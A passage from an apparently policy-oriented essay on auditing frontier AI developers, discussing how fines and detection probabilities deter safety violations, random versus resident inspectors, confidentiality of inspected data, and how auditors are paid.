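| **Fine of 3%, gain lost** | 25% | 50% |
| **Fine of 3%, gain kept** | 33% | 100% |
| **Fine of 1%, gain lost** | 50% | 75% |

The middle row may be the realistic one, because a company that reaches the market early by skipping a safety test could find it hard to give back the customers it won. If it keeps a gain of more than 3% of turnover, the fine cannot deter it even if detection is certain. Longer breaches are also harder to deter. One that earns 1% of turnover a year for three years is worth 3% in all, which raises the threshold from 25% to 50%.

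These thresholds are for the chance of detecting a violation, and an inspection may miss one. If an audit finds 60% of violations, the auditor has to check 42% of developers to deter the smaller breach and 83% to deter the larger. Compulsory annual audits check every developer, so deterrence depends on how likely the audit is to find a violation. If 0.1% of a developer's records are false, checking 288 records at random gives a 25% chance of finding a false one, and checking 693 gives a 50% chance. Both are far fewer than the 3,000 needed for a 95% chance.

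California's fine is much smaller. The law's main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that limit, a breach worth 1% of revenue brings in $5 million, so a single fine of $1 million deters it only if the chance of detection is at least 83%. The required chance of detection gets closer to 100% as companies grow. The White House accord carries no legal fine, so F is whatever a company would lose in reputation and business.

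### Visits or a permanent presence

Supporters of random inspection can point out that an inspector can learn a lot about billions of records from a few thousand checks, and that a developer has to expose only the records the inspector draws. The method also avoids favouritism, and a new inspector can do it as well as an experienced one.

Random inspection works poorly for events that leave no record. An inspector who comes in March may never learn that someone rewired a server in January, or that managers told staff to ignore a worrying test. An evaluator based at the company might find out. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a precedent. Under it, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so placing evaluators in each would not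 take many people.

Keeping evaluators at a company permanently has drawbacks. The company learns their habits, and evaluators who spend years among its staff may come to share its views. They can also be in the building without access to the relevant systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) grades audits by AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Such a scale is useful because the public can learn very little from the word "audit" alone about how much the auditor could see.

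Inspectors can combine continuous monitoring with random checks. Cankaya would have them continuously watch the outside of a data centre, the people who enter it and the cabling of the monitoring equipment, and inspect seals, sensors and optical parts at random. The optical parts would be replaceable during operation, so an inspector could take one to a laboratory at short notice. This division seems right to me, because tampering may leave little trace and has to be seen as it happens, while hashed records can be checked later.

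### What the inspector may see

Developers object that inspection could expose their models, code and customers' data. States worry about exposure even more, because a rival's inspectors might be spies. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. The monitoring devices are also a risk, because their makers could give them hidden functions.

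Those who think the confidentiality problem is manageable would run the checks where the data is held. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the building, and the developer sees everything sent to the inspector. Sampling also helps, since most records never enter the isolated computers used for checking. Cankaya still thinks a leak of a few bits from those computers could matter, and a dishonest inspector could cause faults deliberately to send out one bit at a time. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

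Strict secrecy makes inspections less informative, because an inspector who receives only a pass or a fail cannot notice something odd that nobody thought to test for. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A government would have to choose between letting more people in now and waiting for better equipment.

### Who pays the auditor

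Companies can hire auditors quickly, give them access by contract and pay for expertise. Governments would struggle to match this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspectorate that paid public salaries could lose its best inspectors to the companies they inspect.

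An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to please it. Paying auditors from a common fund and having someone other than the developer assign them, as in Gujarat, would weaken that reason. If the developer committed to its records in advance, the auditors' work would also be easier to check. A second team could draw some of the same records, repeat the computations and compare its results with the first team's report, without auditing the whole company again.
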